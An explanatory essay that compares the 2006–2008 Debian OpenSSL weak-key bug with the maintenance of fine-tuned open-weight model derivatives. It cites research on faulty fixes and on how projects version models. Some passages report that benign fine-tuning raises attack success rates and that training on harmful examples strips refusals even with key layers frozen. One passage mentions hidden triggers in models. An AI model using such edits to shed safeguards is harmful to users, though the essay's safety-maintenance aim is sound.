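Debian is a free operating system that volunteers assemble from thousands of programs that other people write. Each program has a Debian maintainer, who can change it before passing it on to users. One of these programs, OpenSSL, generates the secret keys that protect websites and remote logins. A key is secure only if nobody can guess it, so OpenSSL mixes unpredictable data from the computer into a pool and draws the random numbers for its keys from there.

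In April 2006, a user filed a bug report, Debian's *valgrind-clean the RNG* (2006), about warnings from Valgrind, a tool that finds memory errors. Valgrind warns when a program uses memory that nothing has written to yet, which is usually a mistake. The warnings led to two places in OpenSSL's code that contained the same line:

`MD_Update(&m,buf,j);`

The line adds the contents of a buffer (a stretch of memory) to the pool. *Debian vulnerability has widespread effects* (Edge, 2008) explains why the two copies of the line had very different effects. In the first, the buffer was where OpenSSL was about to write its output, and it held only leftover data, so removing the line did little harm. In the second, the line added whatever data the rest of the program supplied, including the unpredictable data that made the keys secure. OpenSSL's developers had marked the first copy so that users of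 a similar tool could switch it off, but they had not written a comment explaining how the two differed.

A commenter on the blog Financial Cryptography (2008) wrote that the bug report asked to change only the harmless line, and that the Debian maintainer, Kurt Roeckx, extended the fix to the other one. Roeckx did ask OpenSSL's developers first. *The perils of security tools* (Klimov, 2008) quotes his message, which proposed removing both lines but added, "I have no idea what effect this really has on the RNG" (the random number generator). According to a later mailing-list post (Andres P, 2010), an OpenSSL developer replied on 1 May that he was in favour. Commenters on Edge's article who quoted the reply disagreed about whether he supported the removal for all users or only in a version for debugging. Klimov guesses that nobody at OpenSSL checked which code Roeckx was asking about.

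Roeckx removed both lines. *When Private Keys are Public* (Yilek, Rescorla and colleagues, 2009) explains that OpenSSL then mixed in the length of the unpredictable data but not the data itself. Almost nothing varied between runs except the process ID, a number that the operating system gives each running program. According to the Debian Wiki, this left 32,767 possible streams of random numbers for each of three types of computer, or 98,301 in total. An attacker could generate all the resulting keys within days and then look up the secret half of any key on the list.

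Nothing visible stopped working. The keys had the right length and format, and the encryption ran normally. Testing one machine couldn't show that another machine had the same key.

*I discovered the Debian OpenSSL bug* (2024) is a system administrator's account of nearly finding the flaw in 2007. More than half of the new Debian servers at the administrator's company had the same remote login key. An installation script had run the same steps in the same order on each server, so the program that made the key usually got the same process ID. While investigating, the administrator typed extra commands. These changed the process ID and therefore the key, so the problem seemed to disappear. The administrator replaced the duplicate keys and did not report them.

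Luciano Bello discovered that the random number generator in Debian's OpenSSL package was predictable. Debian published its advisory, Weimer (2008), *New openssl packages fix predictable random number generator*, on 13 May 2008. It dates the first vulnerable version to 17 September 2006, so the flaw lasted almost 20 months.

The damage lasted much longer, because correcting OpenSSL didn't replace the keys it had already made. Yilek and colleagues scanned more than 50,000 web servers every day and found 751 with weak keys. Of the servers that were vulnerable four days after the announcement, 30% were still vulnerable almost six months later. People had also copied weak keys to machines that had never run Debian. *Random number generation done wrong* (Heninger, 2017) reports that a 2013 survey still found them on 31,111 servers that accepted remote logins. *16 years of CVE-2008-0166* (Böck,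 2024) reports that a check of 355,055 keys that organizations use to sign email found 855 that were weak because of the flaw.

### What the case has in common with fine-tuning

The patch resembles harmless fine-tuning. Roeckx wanted to remove a warning and didn't intend to change how secure the keys were. The change looked like an improvement, and ordinary use didn't reveal that the keys had become less secure. A volunteer who fine-tunes a model to summarize German news can likewise get better summaries without noticing that the model now refuses fewer harmful requests.

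People drew different lessons at the time. In *The perils of security tools*, Laurie (2008), who worked on OpenSSL, called the case an example of how disastrous blindly fixing a tool's warnings can be. Edge accepted some of Laurie's points but thought OpenSSL's developers should have documented the code. The blog post *Thoughtfulness on the OpenSSL bug* questioned the advice never to fix a bug you don't understand, since people often believe they understand code when they don't. That objection applies even more strongly to models, because a maintainer who strictly followed the advice could never fine-tune one.

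If an unsafe derivative has been online for two years, other people may have merged it into their own models or used it to write training data. Those models and datasets are the counterpart of the weak keys, and withdrawing the derivative would not change them. Debian could publish a program that recognized many of the weak keys, but the affected models and datasets would be harder to find.

### How often fixes fail or don't arrive

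The Debian patch was unusually harmful, but faulty fixes are common. A 2011 study by Yin and colleagues examined fixes to four operating systems, including Linux and FreeBSD. At least 14.8–24.4% of the sampled fixes for bugs discovered after release were incorrect and affected users. If each fix has that chance of being faulty, independently of the others, a series of ten has an 80–94% chance of including at least one faulty fix. Developers who had never worked on the files they were changing made 27% of the incorrect fixes.

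Harmless fine-tuning seems to go wrong more often than software fixes do. In the unprotected chains that Ruellan and Benavides-Prado built from Mistral and Llama, 20 of the 30 different edits raised the attack success rate. This figure isn't directly comparable with the one for software, because some of the rises were small, while a software fix counted as incorrect only if it affected users. Still, maintainers should expect a loss of safety as a normal result of an unprotected edit, whereas software fixes usually work.

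Even a correct fix may not reach every copy of the faulty code. In 2012, Jang, Agrawal and Brumley reported searching more than 2 billion lines of code, including all the packages in several Debian and Ubuntu releases, for code that still matched the version from before any of 376 security patches. They found 15,546 unpatched copies, or about 41 per patch. Not every copy was dangerous, because the surrounding code can make a flaw harmless, but they confirmed 145 real bugs in the newest Debian release they searched.

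Reid, Jahanshahi and Mockus called such leftovers orphan vulnerabilities in 2022 and found them even in popular projects that people were still working on. When they sent patches to a number of maintainers, a small percentage accepted them. Models that all descend directly from one original would have the same problem. If one group removes a hidden trigger from its legal model, the trigger remains in everyone else's models, and the other groups may not respond to an offer of help.

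Projects can also lose the people who maintain them. Avelino and colleagues reported in 2019 that 315 of 1,932 popular projects on GitHub, a site for sharing code, had lost all their main developers at some point. New developers took over in 128 of them (41%). Miller and colleagues found in 2025 that many projects kept using widely used JavaScript packages after the maintainers had abandoned them. Projects removed an abandoned package significantly faster when its maintainers had announced they were stopping.

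### How projects treat the models they depend on

Much of the software that uses open-weight models loads them by name, as it would a library (a package of ready-made code). In *When AI Models Become Dependencies*, Banyongrakkul, Zahedi and colleagues (2026) compared how projects change their models with how they change their libraries. They studied 2,814 pairs of consecutive releases from 310 Python projects on GitHub, starting with each project's first release that used a Hugging Face model.

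| | Models | Libraries |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs of releases with a change | 14.4% | 38.1% |
| Additions, as a share of all changes | 88.6% | 37.6% |
| Removals | 8.3% | 23.1% |
| Replacements | 3.1% | 0.3% |
| Version updates | Not measurable | 38.9% |

Projects rarely removed models. Among release lines where the number of models grew, the typical line ended with twice as many as it started with. These figures include every place in the code that loads a model, so loading the same model in a second place counts as an addition.

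The researchers also found written reasons for 328 of the changes. The most common was to add a new function. About a third involved testing, and developers often added a model just to check another model or the code around it. None of the 20 kinds of reason was that a model had become unsafe. This is weak evidence about safety, because many of the models were small language-processing tools, such as BERT, that were never trained to refuse requests. But it suggests that many projects warned about an unsafe derivative would have no routine for replacing it.

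Version updates are missing from the table because models rarely have version numbers. Only 15.9% of the 539 models in the study had any sign of a version in their name. Banyongrakkul and colleagues cite a finding that 12% of projects specify which revision of a model they want. The others normally get whatever the uploader most recently posted under that name, so they would receive a safety repair or a harmful edit automatically. The name may not show that the model has changed. *Exploring the Lifecycle and Maintenance Practices of Pre-Trained Models* (Koohjani and Costa, 2025) cites an analysis of over 52,000 models in which 40.87% of updates to the weight files were not reflected in the name.

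### Published models that fall behind their source code

Developers often keep a model's training code on GitHub and publish the weights on Hugging Face. *On the synchronization between Hugging Face pre-trained language models* (Ajibode, Bangash and colleagues, 2025) compared the timing of changes on the two sites for 325 model families. When work began on GitHub, activity on Hugging Face followed after 15.8 days on average. The delay was about 9 days for recent and middle-aged families and 24 days for the oldest ones.

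In the most common pattern, activity on GitHub and Hugging Face overlapped only partly, and it often continued on one site after stopping on the other. This pattern accounted for 15.5% of recent model families and 60% of the oldest. A difference in timing doesn't prove that users are missing anything, since many changes to training code don't affect the published model. The researchers read 80 changes developers made on GitHub while the Hugging Face page was inactive for at least three months, and judged that most didn't need to appear there.

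In one family, however, corrections to the tokenizer, which splits text into tokens, never reached Hugging Face. In another, developers fixed faults in the training code but did not upload new weights, though the faults required them. As with Debian's keys, correcting the program that produced the weights does not fix the weights people already have.

It is unclear whether more volunteers would help. Ajibode and colleagues report strong negative correlations between the number of contributors to a family and how well they coordinate. But their medians seem to contradict this. Families that updated both sites together most regularly had a median of 48.5 GitHub contributors, while those with the common, partly overlapping pattern had 5.

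### Where the comparison breaks down

Software maintainers have several advantages over model maintainers, most obviously that they can read a change. The Debian patch disabled two lines, and anyone who knew the code could have spotted the mistake. Merging even a small adapter can change millions of weights, and a reviewer couldn't learn anything about refusals by reading the new values. Access doesn't guarantee that anyone will find a fault, though. Debian's mistake stayed in public code for almost 20 months, which is a reason to be cautious about the argument in Nvidia's open letter that open weights let more people find and fix weaknesses.

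Programmers can also divide a program into modules, so that a change in one part has limited effects on the others. Parnas had recommended this since the 1970s, and it was one of his main defences against software ageing. A model's weights have no such boundaries. When Lee and colleagues froze the layers that seemed to matter for refusal, training on harmful examples still removed the refusals by changing other layers. The closest equivalent to a module is a component outside the weights, such as a filter or a document collection, which a maintainer can replace without changing the weights.

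Testing is incomplete for both software and models, but a programmer can often state exactly what a function should return. Nobody can list every harmful request a model should refuse, let alone every acceptable answer to a borderline one.

Debian's maintainers could also rely on other people's work. They made a small change to the old OpenSSL in Debian's stable version, so users didn't have to move to a newer OpenSSL to get the fix. People who keep old software safe for years often copy fixes this way from newer versions that the original developers still maintain. A frozen model has no newer version to copy fixes from, and its developer may no longer answer questions.

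In other ways, models are easier to maintain than old software. The original weights don't decay, and a checksum (a short code computed from a file) can confirm that a copy is exact. If edits have ruined a derivative, a maintainer can start again from the original. Programmers can restore old source code too, but an old program may no longer run on new computers or exchange data with other programs. Old weights avoid only part of this problem, because they still need a matching tokenizer and a program that can load them.

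A bad branch of a model is also easier to abandon than old software. A company that leaves an old accounting system has to move its records and retrain its staff, whereas switching between two derivatives of the same model may only mean changing one name in the code and repeating the tests. Different groups can also keep separate derivatives instead of fitting every change into one shared version. But people don't necessarily switch just because it is easy. Banyongrakkul and colleagues counted only 44 replacements among 1,426 model changes.

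### Practices worth borrowing

Some software practices carry over to models because they don't require reading the weights. If the administrator in 2007 had told other people about the duplicate keys, someone might have found the cause a year earlier. Model maintainers could share odd results and compare how related derivatives answer the same requests. If several independent derivatives give the same unsafe answer to a request the original refuses, a shared parent or training set is a likely cause. If only one does, its latest edit is the first thing to check.

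A developer who plans to stop releasing open models could explain what later maintainers need to preserve, which OpenSSL's developers had not done. Individual weights can't be commented like lines of code, so the best substitute would be to publish the safety examples, the test requests and the original model's results on those requests. A volunteer could then check whether an edited model has lost any refusals without knowing how the model produces them.

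Maintainers can give every update its own version number, and projects can specify the exact revision they have tested. Those projects will then no longer receive repairs automatically, so someone has to tell them about each one. A volunteer who stops looking after a derivative should put a notice on its model card, because the study of abandoned packages suggests that such notices prompt people to move away. When a derivative turns out to be unsafe, its maintainer should list the merged models and datasets that came from it, or people will go on using them long after the derivative is gone.
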